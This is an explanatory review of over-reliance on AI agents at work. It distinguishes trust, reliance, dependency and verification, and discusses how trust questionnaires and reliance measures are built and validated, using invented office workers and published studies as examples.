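# Over-reliance on AI agents at work: how trust, reliance, dependency and verification differ and how each is measured

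## What people mean by over-reliance on AI at work

Over-reliance on AI roughly means relying on an AI system more than is warranted, though people do not always use the term in the same way. Engineers and psychologists studied the problem earlier in machines such as autopilots and factory alarms. It now extends to chatbots and to AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet to carry out a task in several steps, with limited human input between steps.

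Suppose an analyst at an insurance firm owes her manager a quarterly report on claims. She gives an agent the data and a paragraph of instructions, and it pulls the figures, builds the charts and drafts twelve pages. She reads the summary, changes a sentence and sends the report. Researchers would say she has delegated the task, meaning she has handed over the work and some authority over how to do it. A colleague who sees this happen every quarter says she over-relies on the agent.

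A colleague who says that an employee relies too much on an AI agent might mean that the employee trusts it too much, and believes it to be better with claims data than it is. To find out, one would have to ask her what she expects of the agent and compare her answer with its record. The colleague might instead mean that she sends out the agent's work when she shouldn't. That depends on which reports she sent and whether they were right, whatever she thinks of the agent. The complaint could also be that she can no longer write a report herself. Nobody could tell this from the reports she has sent, so one would have to take the agent away for a while. Or perhaps she doesn't check the agent's work, which a log of the files she opened before sending it would largely show. One of these complaints can be true without the others. For example, if she doesn't check the agent's figures but they happen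 to be correct, she has still sent out a good report.

Published definitions also group trust, reliance and dependency together. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes over-reliance as occurring when users "excessively trust and depend on the model". It lists unnoticed mistakes and inadequate oversight as possible results, and the same paragraph discusses the loss of important skills. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, has a single risk category for users "anthropomorphizing, trusting, or relying on AI systems" and for the emotional or material dependence that follows. An expert who considered that category serious could have been thinking of any of these.

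*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance more strictly, as a behaviour in which a person accepts a wrong output or delegates a decision that she should have kept. The paper distinguishes this from trust and from "overdependence", a pattern in which people substitute the system for their own judgement and learning. Over-reliance and overdependence can each occur without the other. But the same researchers used a different definition when they counted cases of over-reliance in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They had three language models label 1,339 incidents by whether people had relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations invented by a language model meet both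 definitions. An analyst who skips the checks on an output that happens to be correct meets only the second, although a case like hers is unlikely to appear in a database of incidents.

It helps to see what kind of thing each idea refers to.

| Term | What it is | In the analyst's case |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude: expecting the system to help when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose | She expects the claims figures to be right |
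| Reliance | A behaviour: acting on the system's output, or letting it act | She sends the report |
| Dependency | A condition: work, skill or wellbeing suffers when the system goes away | She could not write the report alone |
| Verification | An activity: gathering evidence about whether an output is correct before acting on it | She compares the figures with the source data |
| Appropriate reliance | A judgement on reliance, case by case | She was right to send this report and wrong to send that one |
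| Calibrated reliance | A judgement on the level of reliance over a run of cases | She leans on the agent more where it is reliable and little is at stake |

The wording for trust follows Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something shown by which pieces of advice a person accepts or rejects. Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system and means how far it deserves trust for a given task.

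In these terms, over-reliance is relying on an agent when one should not, and under-reliance is failing to rely on it when one should. Of the colleague's possible complaints, only the complaint that the analyst sends out the agent's work when she shouldn't is strictly about over-reliance. It is also the one that needs an outside standard, because watching her send a report doesn't show whether she should have sent it. To judge that, one has to know whether the report was right, or at least whether she had good reason to expect it to be.

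### Four workers

Four invented office workers, all with access to AI agents, show how far the ideas can separate.

Ana distrusts her AI agent because she has seen it make up a figure. She uses it for everything anyway, because her deadlines leave no time to do the work by hand. A training course on the failings of AI would do little for her, because she already knows about them. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes a similar combination among students, who doubted AI answers because of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied heavily on AI. The paper attributes this to social advantages such as accessibility and anonymity, whereas Ana's reason is lack of time. Its evidence comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions with students rather than employees. It shows that low trust and high reliance can occur together, but gives little indication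 of how often they do.

Ben thinks the agent is excellent but seldom opens it. Lee and See note that an operator may trust automation and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. If a task takes Ben ten minutes and writing the instructions takes him nine, he will probably do the task himself. He would rank near the top of the office on a trust questionnaire but near the bottom in a usage log. Whether he under-relies on the agent depends on how much better off he would be with its help.

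Chen checks every output against the sources and corrects any errors, but he could no longer do the job without the agent. Someone who counted only the errors he lets through would think he uses the agent well, and would discover his dependence only when the agent was unavailable. Ibrahim and colleagues say that overdependence can arise without over-reliance, as in Chen's case.

Whether someone over-relies on an AI agent depends on the definition. Suppose Dee uses an agent to file routine expense receipts and accepts its output without checking. It files 995 of 1,000 receipts correctly, and each misfiled one wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance narrowly, as accepting incorrect AI predictions, and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. By that definition, Dee over-relies five times. A manager who defines over-reliance as not checking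 would count 1,000 times. Someone who considers whether her reliance suits the agent's record and the consequences of a mistake might conclude that she doesn't over-rely at all.

### From automation to advice to agents

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on cockpits, control rooms and ships. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used four terms to describe how people deal with automation. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers design or introduce automation without due regard for its effect on human performance. Ana's case involves a little abuse in this sense, since whoever set her deadlines also determined how much she would use the agent.

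People still cite Lee and See's examples of misuse and disuse of automation. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. For disuse, they described operators in some paper mills who rejected the automated controllers their employers had installed.

Parasuraman and Riley attributed disuse mainly to false alarms, which are common when faults are rare. If an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of normal checks, and a fault occurs once in 10,000 checks, the operator hears about a hundred false alarms for every real one. An operator who then stops listening is making an understandable mistake, and a designer who ignored the rarity of faults when setting the alarm is partly responsible.

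Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, turned misuse and disuse into error rates. In one experiment that they describe, participants saw about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. A computer aid gave its verdict first. Depending on the group, the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The researchers took misuse to be the probability that a participant erred when the aid was wrong, and disuse to be the probability that a participant erred when the aid was right:

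- misuse: P(error | aid wrong) = 0.27
- disuse: P(error | aid right) = 0.13

So people erred more often by agreeing with the aid when it was wrong than by disagreeing with it when it was right. The first figure probably overstates misuse. Some of those participants would have missed the soldier even without the aid, so their agreement with it doesn't show that they relied on it.

In related experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. They then chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons on ten randomly chosen slides. This time disuse was more common, and even among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% chose their own decisions. In one of these experiments, only 23% of participants explained their choice by saying that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute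 the reversal to the order of events, since people who have already answered cannot use the aid as a shortcut. That may well be right, but choosing whose answers count is also a different decision from making 200 quick judgements, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the order from the effect of the type of decision.

Research on AI adopted a setup in which a machine advises and a person decides. Ibrahim and colleagues link this setup to the judge-advisor framework from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation and decides what to do with it. The number of studies with an AI as the advisor rose sharply around 2020. These studies typically used models that predict a single label, which made reliance easy to count because participants either followed the label or did not. Reliance on chatbots is harder to count because a person can use the argument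 in an answer without accepting its conclusion, or pick up a phrase in the third exchange that shapes what she writes after the tenth.

AI agents do the task themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) points out that in most earlier studies, the human made the decisions and the AI assisted on tasks that researchers had selected. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) says that the effect of trust on delegation to agents still needs to be examined. Much of what researchers know about over-reliance therefore comes from studying people who were looking at a recommendation, which is a different position from that of the analyst with her twelve-page report.

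### Measuring what nobody can see

Trust is invisible, and dependency mostly stays hidden until the agent is unavailable. Psychologists call such a quality a *construct*, meaning that it cannot be observed directly and has to be inferred from a measure. The analyst's trust in her agent is a construct, but the number of reports she sends in a quarter is not, since anyone can count them.

A *scale* is a set of questionnaire items that researchers combine into one score. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) explains that several items work better than one because researchers can then isolate the error each item brings. For example, agreement with "I would bet my bonus on the agent's figures" reflects both trust and how a person feels about betting. The feeling about betting affects the score much less when researchers average that response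 with responses to four other statements about the agent's figures.

*Factor analysis* is a statistical method for working out how many constructs underlie a set of answers. Suppose 300 employees respond to six items, three about the agent's accuracy and three about how they would cope without it. If answers within each group rise and fall together, but the two groups are only weakly related, the analysis will produce two factors. If all six rise and fall together, it will produce one. The researcher then has to name the factors, and a hurried researcher can mislabel a factor as trust when its items are about habit.

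*Internal consistency* is the degree to which the items of a scale vary together, and the usual statistic for it is Cronbach's alpha. For standardised items, with *k* the number of items and *r* the average correlation between them,

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Five items with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of 2 / 2.6, or about 0.77. This is above the customary minimum of 0.7, which *A systematic literature review of cybersecurity scales assessing information security awareness* also recommends. Ten items with the same average correlation give 0.87. A long questionnaire can therefore have a good alpha when its items are only moderately correlated, and even a very high alpha doesn't show whether the items measure trust or something else.

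*Criterion validity* is how well a score predicts the behaviour or outcome it should predict. An employer could give staff a trust scale in January, plant errors in the agent's reports in February, and record who passes them on. Ana, for example, would score low on the scale but might still pass on many errors. If high scorers pass on no more errors than low scorers, the scale may still measure an attitude well, but it won't help the employer identify people who over-rely on the agent.

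*Discriminant validity* is evidence that a measure does not simply duplicate a measure of a different construct. If scores on a new dependency scale correlate at 0.95 with scores on an old trust scale, the new scale probably measures little that the old one doesn't. One convention treats a correlation below 0.8 between two factors as a sign that they are distinct. *The attitudes to inclusion and Teacher Efficacy for Inclusive Practices scales*, a study of questionnaires for Swiss teachers, applies this convention. This rule of thumb is lenient, and two badly worded scales will also correlate weakly because random error in the answers lowers the correlation.

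Boateng and colleagues also warn of contamination, where the definition behind a scale overlaps with other constructs in the field. An "over-reliance scale" with items on trust, skipped checks and fading skills would be an example. Chen and Dee could get the same total on it, even if his score came from fading skills and hers from skipped checks.

### The 74% who worry about dependence

Acceleration Community of Companies' *ACC Intelligence Research Finds Workers Fear AI Dependency More Than Job Replacement* (August 2026) reports, based on a single survey item, that 74% of US workers are more concerned about becoming too dependent on AI than about falling behind in adopting it. The company, a network of marketing and communications agencies, commissioned the survey. DKC Analytics, which belongs to the same network, surveyed 1,000 full-time employees on the polling platform Pollfish on a single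 day in May.

The item compares two worries, so the 74% includes both people who are frightened of dependence and people who are barely worried about either but mind dependence slightly more. According to the first bullet point of the press release, workers "increasingly fear" dependence, but a comparison of worries doesn't establish fear, and one day of fieldwork cannot show an increase. The press release's title also refers to job replacement, whereas the item refers to falling behind.

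The word "dependent" is also ambiguous. Chen could choose that answer because he can't do his job alone, which is dependency in the strict sense. Ana could choose it because she uses the agent for everything and resents it, Dee because she has realized that she never checks, and someone else because he suspects that he believes the agent too readily. Some of the 74% may not rely on AI at all, since only 76% of the respondents use it, whether at work or at home. The company interprets the anxiety differently. *There's a new 'dominant anxiety' rising from AI use* (Tilo, 2026), an article in the trade publication *Human Resources Director*, quotes the company's report as saying that the anxiety is about "losing yourself to the tools you're using to keep up".

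Asking about each worry separately is somewhat more informative. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* reports that, of 2,900 full-time workers in the UK, 42% worried about becoming overly dependent on AI, 35% about losing critical skills and 28% about being able to identify errors and bias. The 42% shouldn't be compared with the American 74%, because the two surveys asked different questions. Taken on their own, the British figures show that at least 14% of respondents worried about dependence but not about spotting errors. As with the American survey, it is unclear what those people meant by dependence. Some may be in Chen's position and others in Ana's.

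## Trust as an attitude, and what trust questionnaires measure

Most research on trust in AI builds on two definitions. In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing about trust in organisations, defined it as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", based on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Lee and See adapted the idea to machines. In their definition, introduced in the previous section, trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. By "agent" they meant any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf, including a ship's autopilot or an AI agent.

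Each condition excludes something that people might loosely call trust. If the insurance analyst asks her agent for a limerick for a colleague's card and would happily throw away a bad one, she isn't vulnerable, because she has nothing to lose. If she has already added up the claims herself, she isn't uncertain about the total and doesn't need to trust the agent's figure. She may be sure that the agent will write dates in the American order, but unless she wants them that way, she is predicting its behaviour rather than expecting help with a goal. Trust also requires that she expect the agent to help. Ana, who uses her agent only because of her deadlines, is vulnerable to its mistakes but doesn't expect it to do well, so she doesn't trust it under either definition.

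The definitions differ over whether trust is a willingness or an attitude. Lee and See place it in a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an analyst believes that an agent has made few mistakes, feels confident in it, intends to use it for the next report, and then does so if the system is working. Lee and See define trust as the confidence, while Mayer and colleagues' definition is closer to the intention. Lee and See object to treating trust as an intention or a behaviour because both also depend on things like workload and people's confidence in their own skills. A researcher who measures either one might therefore be measuring the effects of workload rather than trust.

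Mayer and colleagues thought that trust in a person rests on that person's ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See's counterparts for automation are performance, process and purpose, meaning what the system does, how it works and why it was built. The analyst might trust her agent because its last six reports were accurate, because she has seen how it reconciles its totals with the ledger, or because she believes its developer designed it for this kind of work. Lee and See note that trust with only one basis can be fragile. If her trust rests entirely on the six accurate reports, an error in the next one could destroy it.

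### Trustworthiness and calibration

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, and trustworthiness is a property of the system, but psychologists also use "trustworthiness" for a person's impression of the system. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness. Developers can make a system more trustworthy without making people trust it more. For example, an engineer could make the analyst's agent more accurate without the analyst noticing. A neater page layout could also make the agent seem more accurate when nothing else had changed.

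Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do, which is different from how much the person trusts it. Suppose an agent gets 95% of claims totals right but only 60% of forecasts, and the office needs equal numbers of each. The analyst expects those rates, while a colleague expects 78% for both. Their average trust is about the same and matches the agent's overall record, but the colleague trusts the forecasts far too much and the totals too little. Lee and See would say that his trust lacks *functional specificity*, because it doesn't distinguish between the agent's functions. They use *resolution* for how much trust changes when capability changes. If an update raised the agent's forecasting accuracy from 60% to 90% and the colleague's expectation rose only from 78% to 80%, his trust would have poor resolution.

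A person can also reach the right level of trust by luck. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) calls trust that matches the system "well-grounded" and trust that rests on good evidence "justified". Someone who correctly guessed 95% without looking at the agent's record would have well-grounded but unjustified trust. If an update then changed the agent's performance, they would have no reason to revise their guess.

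### The argument that AI can only be relied on

Lee and See's definition applies equally to people and machines, which some philosophers consider a mistake. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)" (reported in Zanotti and Schiaffonati's *Keep Trusting*).

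The argument draws on Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier noted that customers who no longer trust their local shop, because someone has poisoned some of its food, may still have no choice but to rely on it. She suggested that trust depends on another person's good will, whereas reliance can rest on their habits, fear or self-interest. For example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed.

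Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform.
2. Trust takes more than this. The person who trusts depends on the other's good will, or on the other's commitment to do what they ought to do, and so can suffer betrayal as well as disappointment.
3. An AI system has no good will, and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does.
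4. People can therefore rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) defines trust by five conditions. A person who trusts someone to do something is confident that they will do it, believes them competent, is vulnerable to their actions, may feel betrayed if they fail, and expects them to act from a suitable motive. Ryan thinks that AI can meet the conditions about confidence, competence and vulnerability, but not those about betrayal and motive, so it does not meet the full definition. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) similarly contrasts AI systems with human clinicians, who can have good will towards a patient and be motivated to act in the patient's interests.

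Whether AI can be trusted depends largely on whether trust requires good will or commitment. What Ryan calls the rational account defines trust as a prediction about what someone will do, regardless of their motives, and AI can meet that standard. Ryan answers that this account describes reliance rather than trust, but that is partly a decision about how to use a word. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, likewise treats the dispute as a question about whether to extend the concept of trust to things that aren't agents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adopts a broader sense of trust, partly to match everyday speech, while accepting that talk of trustworthy AI can encourage people to see the technology as human.

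Some accounts of trust would also rule out calibrating it. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who held that to trust someone is to trust *him* and not certain things about him. On this view, a manager who decides task by task what to leave to an assistant has kept the final judgement for herself and doesn't trust the assistant at all. Baier's account fits more easily with calibration, because she analyses trust as A trusting B with some valued thing C. In her example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents trusted her with, even if she meant well.

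Another reply keeps the strict sense of trust but applies it to people. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) suggests that users rely on the technology and trust its supplier. The analyst could rely on her agent's arithmetic and trust the company that sells the agent not to switch to a cheaper model without telling her. If it did, she could feel betrayed by the company. This largely answers Ryan's worry that talk of trusting AI distracts from its developers' responsibility.

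The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has argued that people may have a "quasi trust" in machines that appear to them as social others. Ryan calls this misplaced trust, because it may give people a false idea of what AI is. But misplaced trust is still an attitude, and psychologists can measure it. Everett and colleagues similarly argue that even if AI cannot take part in a relationship of trust, whether people treat it as if it could is a separate question. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI", but not to say the same of the moon or the number five.

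Those comparisons are a rather easy test, because people don't rely on the moon to do tasks for them. A ladder would be a harder test, because people depend on ladders and might well say they trust one without thinking it has good intentions. Everett and colleagues do have other evidence that people apply social rules to computers and see personalities in them. None of this refutes Ryan, who could accept it all as evidence of a widespread mistake, but it does show that researchers have something to measure.

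### The main questionnaires

A 2021 review found 30 scales for measuring aspects of trust in technology, according to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). The most widely used is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. They grouped words that people link to trust in machines and drew 12 items from the groups. Five items express suspicion, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are mostly favourable, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system has integrity". Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. On that view, a researcher can reverse the scores for the five suspicion items and average all 12.

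The philosophical argument applies more to some of these items than to others. Ryan could accept "The system is reliable" as a statement about reliance, but "The system has integrity" attributes a character to a machine. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) describes both trust and distrust as ways of treating someone as a person, which would make "The system is deceptive" just as questionable. Respondents answer such items anyway, but some may mean that the system has bad intentions and others that it is often wrong, and both would get the same score.

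*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested Jian's scale on AI in two studies of 270 Americans each. Participants read a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps people choose a mobile phone plan. One study varied how well the system performed and the other varied its integrity. The system described more favourably always scored higher, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. These differences are very large, but the researchers had piloted the descriptions to make sure readers would notice the contrast. Two fairly good agents at work are harder to tell apart.

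Once the researchers added trust scores, their statistical models explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the system. This is weaker evidence of criterion validity than it sounds, because the intention items included "I would follow the system's recommendation", and participants answered them straight after "I can trust the system", about the same imaginary product. Anyone who had given a 7 to the trust item would have felt inconsistent giving a 2 to the intention item. The researchers acknowledge that intentions are a limited substitute for behaviour.

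Twelve items are a lot to answer after every task, so the researchers also made a three-item short form, which asks how far respondents are confident in the AI assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 participants, the short form did about as well as the full scale. The short form's alpha of 0.97 means, by the formula in the previous section, that the three items have an average correlation above 0.9, so respondents treat them as almost the same question. None of the items mentions integrity, but scores still fell when the system lacked it. An employer who saw the score fall would therefore know that something was wrong, but not whether staff thought the agent was incompetent or unfair.

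Hoffman and colleagues assembled the eight-item Trust Scale for the AI Context in 2023 from existing questionnaires, including Jian's. A typical item is "The outputs of the AI are very predictable", and only one item is negative ("I am wary of the AI"). They did not publish evidence of the scale's validity. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) found that a single factor fitted the answers well. Scores also correlated at 0.93 with the favourable items on Jian's scale, so a researcher who used both would learn little from the second.

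These scales barely measure feelings. Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, developed a scale that separates *cognitive trust*, which concerns qualities such as competence and reliability, from *affective trust*, which concerns qualities such as care and empathy. Respondents place the system between two opposite adjectives, a format called a semantic differential. The 18 cognitive pairs include "Unreliable – Reliable" and "Incompetent – Competent", and the 9 affective pairs include "Apathetic – Empathetic" and "Ignoring – Caring". They started with 33 pairs, had 151 people use them to rate human and AI agents in written scenarios, and dropped six that didn't fit clearly into one group.

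| Scale | Items | Response options | Structure | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation Scale | 12 | 1 to 7 | One dimension as designed, two factors in later analyses | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| Its short form | 3 | 1 to 7 | One score | 0.97 |
| Trust Scale for the AI Context | 8 | 1 to 5 | One factor | 0.95 |
| Semantic differential scale | 27 | −2 to 2 | Cognitive and affective trust | 0.98 and 0.96 |

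Shang and colleagues' two factors, affective and cognitive trust, correlate at 0.78, just under the conventional limit of 0.8 for treating them as distinct. In a follow-up, 44 participants read two conversations in which a chatbot advised a lonely user. The researchers had used ChatGPT to make one chatbot warmer than the other. The warmer one scored 0.95 points higher on affective trust, but also 0.80 points higher on cognitive trust. Warmth may make a chatbot seem more competent than it is. But warmth is arguably part of advising a lonely user well, so the result might not carry over to claims reports.

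A larger experiment, with 168 participants, varied a chatbot's competence and warmth separately and included a conversation about a Wi-Fi problem. Warmth made little difference to general trust when the chatbot seemed competent, but a considerable difference when it didn't. This might worry an employer, since it suggests that a pleasant manner increases trust mainly in systems that don't deserve it.

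### Trust and distrust

Distrust may not be just a low level of trust. A new employee who has never used the agent and a colleague who has caught it inventing a figure might both decline to say they trust it, but only the colleague has a reason to be suspicious. Scharowski and colleagues examined this question in a preregistered experiment, with their hypotheses and methods recorded in advance. Each of the 1,485 participants, all US residents, watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, and the AI performed badly in one of the two. For example, the bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad vehicle approached a pedestrian at a crossing without seeming to slow down.

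Participants then completed Jian's scale and the Trust Scale for the AI Context. Treating Jian's 12 items as one dimension fit the data poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.887 (1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual minimum). A version with separate trust and distrust factors reached 0.961, but the researchers had also removed two items from it. "I am wary of the AI" was related to both factors, and "I am familiar with the AI" was only weakly related to the rest. Some of the improvement could therefore come from dropping these items rather than from separating trust and distrust. The new version still scored 0.110 on another index, which measures misfit and should be below 0.06.

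The trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.67. A standard correction for random error in the answers divides this by the square root of the product of the two alphas, here 0.96 and 0.86:

−0.67 / √(0.96 × 0.86) ≈ −0.74.

People who trust the AI more therefore tend to distrust it less, but the two scores are not exact opposites. Negative feelings were more closely linked to distrust than to trust, and positive feelings were more closely linked to trust than to distrust.

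The two factors may instead come from how the items are worded. All the distrust items on Jian's scale are negative, and the trust items are not. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others miss that an item has changed direction. Either habit can make the negative items cluster together even if trust and distrust are a single attitude. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two factors and could not rule out this explanation. A better test would add negative items about performance, such as "The AI is unreliable", and check which factor they joined.

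Scharowski and colleagues illustrate the combination of high trust and high distrust with someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. This person could have high trust for one task and low trust for the other, so the example doesn't require two constructs. They say that their design cannot settle whether trust has one dimension or two. Their advice to score the two sets of items separately is still sensible, because averaging them would hide the difference between the new employee and the suspicious colleague.

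### What a trust score leaves out

You cannot tell from a trust score alone whether the trust is deserved. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot that answered every question correctly averaged 4.53 out of 7 on the trust items. Some caution would be reasonable even with that perfect record, because the questions were as easy as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and the chatbot might do worse on harder ones. No point on the scale corresponds to being right 90% of the time. One of the questionnaires that Everett and colleagues list, designed for robots, asks instead what percentage of the time the robot will "function successfully". An employer could compare the answer with a log of what the robot did.

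A trust score also does not show what people do, as Ben and Ana illustrate. A few questionnaires include items about behavior, such as "I am careful when using" the system, but these record what people say about how careful they are.

A trust score may also not show which system people have in mind. An employee who rates her trust in "AI" as 5 out of 7 may be averaging her views of a chatbot, a satnav and a system she saw on the news. Everett and colleagues recommend asking "Trust which AI to do what?" instead of whether people trust AI. They cite a survey of 48,340 people worldwide in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff.

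The systems themselves can also differ in how often they guess when they lack the answer. Suppose two models can each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining ten, one guesses wrongly six times and answers "I don't know" four times, a guessing rate of 60%. The other has a guessing rate of 5%, so it gives one wrong answer in every 200 questions.

An employee who expects a model to admit when it doesn't know would be badly mistaken about a model that often guesses, and nearly always right about one that rarely does. Nobody can tell whether her score on the questionnaire item "I can trust the AI" is too high, because there is no single record of the AI's behavior to compare it with.

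Naming the company would not solve the problem, since one company can offer several models with different guessing rates. Even naming the model would leave the task unspecified. The guessing rate covers only questions that a model cannot answer, so a model that can answer only 40 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 15% of the rest would give nine wrong answers, more than the model with the 60% rate. These are also factual questions, whereas the analyst's agent works from a spreadsheet of claims, and its error rate there could be quite different.

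## Reliance as behaviour, and how weakly trust predicts it

Reliance is a behaviour, so a colleague could tell from the insurance analyst's outbox that she relies on her agent, without asking her. Human-factors researchers often call this behaviour "dependence", but they don't mean dependency.

Some acts are harder to interpret than sending a report. If the agent recommends paying a claim and the analyst pays it, she might have done so without the recommendation.

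### Three ways to count reliance

Researchers commonly use one of three measures:

- *Agreement fraction* = decisions that match the AI's advice / all decisions with advice. If the analyst's final decisions match the advice on 80 of 100 claims, it is 0.80.
- *Switch fraction* = switches to the AI's answer / cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI. If she first disagrees on 25 of those claims and switches on 5, it is 5/25 = 0.20.
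- *Weight of advice* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate). If she values a claim at £1,000, the AI suggests £2,000 and she settles on £1,300, it is 300/1,000 = 0.30.

The first two examples describe the same 100 claims. The analyst agreed with the AI on 80 of them, but she had reached the same answer alone on 75, so the advice changed her mind only five times. An employer who saw only the agreement fraction could easily conclude that she follows the AI blindly. Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates and runs from 0 for someone who ignores the advice to 1 for someone who adopts it completely. None of the three measures shows whether she was right to rely on the AI. All five of her switches could have been mistakes, so later measures, such as RAIR and RSR, also account for who was right.

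The switch fraction and weight of advice require an answer given before the advice, so researchers usually measure them with the judge-advisor design, in which a participant answers a question, sees the advice and answers again. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave each participant 30 problems in this format. After the second answer, participants saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

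In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a helpful record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with an unhelpful record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two models were equally persuasive. The abstract describes these percentages as how often people "trust" the models, but they measure reliance.

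The design has some drawbacks. Answering first may make people less likely to follow the advice, as Dzindolet and colleagues suspected. Researchers also learn nothing from the design about people who agree with the AI from the start. And it differs from ordinary office work, where the analyst doesn't write her own twelve-page report before she reads the agent's.

### Alarms and silence

Research on alarms uses "reliance" in a narrower sense. Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, follows Meyer's 2004 distinction between *compliance*, which is acting on an alarm, and *reliance*, which is not acting when there is no alarm.

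Suppose an agent screens 200 claims for fraud and flags 20. If the analyst investigates 18 of the flagged claims, her compliance is 18/20 = 0.90. If she leaves 171 of the 180 unflagged claims alone, her reliance is 171/180 = 0.95. The nine unflagged claims she investigates are the only sign that she doubts the agent's decisions not to flag.

False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed faults mainly reduce reliance. Patton describes an experiment in which people whose aid missed many targets looked over at the automated task more often when the aid was silent. Staff could therefore give the same low trust score to an agent that flags too many claims and to one that flags too few, even if they had reacted to the two agents quite differently.

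Trust can correlate with reliance and compliance in opposite directions. Huegli and colleagues (2022), whose results Patton tabulates, found correlations of 0.13 to 0.20 between trust and reliance, but −0.03 to −0.22 between trust and compliance. These correlations are small, and some may be due to chance. Still, a study that averaged them would find almost no relationship and wouldn't show why.

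### How far trust and reliance go together

Many researchers have used reliance as a measure of trust, which makes sense only if the two are closely related. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the evidence in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation between trust and reliance across people was quite low. The average in the review in Patton's dissertation was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Of 100 employees with above-average trust, roughly 55 would also rely on the system more than average, compared with 50 if trust made no difference.

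The dissertation's average of 0.15 combines 25 correlations from ten papers, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. The 0.71 comes from an experiment with six people, and five of the 25 correlations come from a single paper. One paper reported a significant correlation with reliance but gave no figure for a non-significant one with compliance, and Patton says this omission may skew the average slightly. The average is therefore rough, but the true correlation would have to be much higher for reliance to be a good substitute for a trust questionnaire.

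Trust and reliance can rise together even when the correlation between them across people is low. When experimenters made automation more reliable, both usually rose. Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. For example, an update that raised trust from 50 to 70 on a 100-point scale might raise the share of outputs that staff accept from 50% to only 60%. A manager who used the trust survey to estimate the change in behaviour would correctly predict an increase but overestimate its size by a factor of two.

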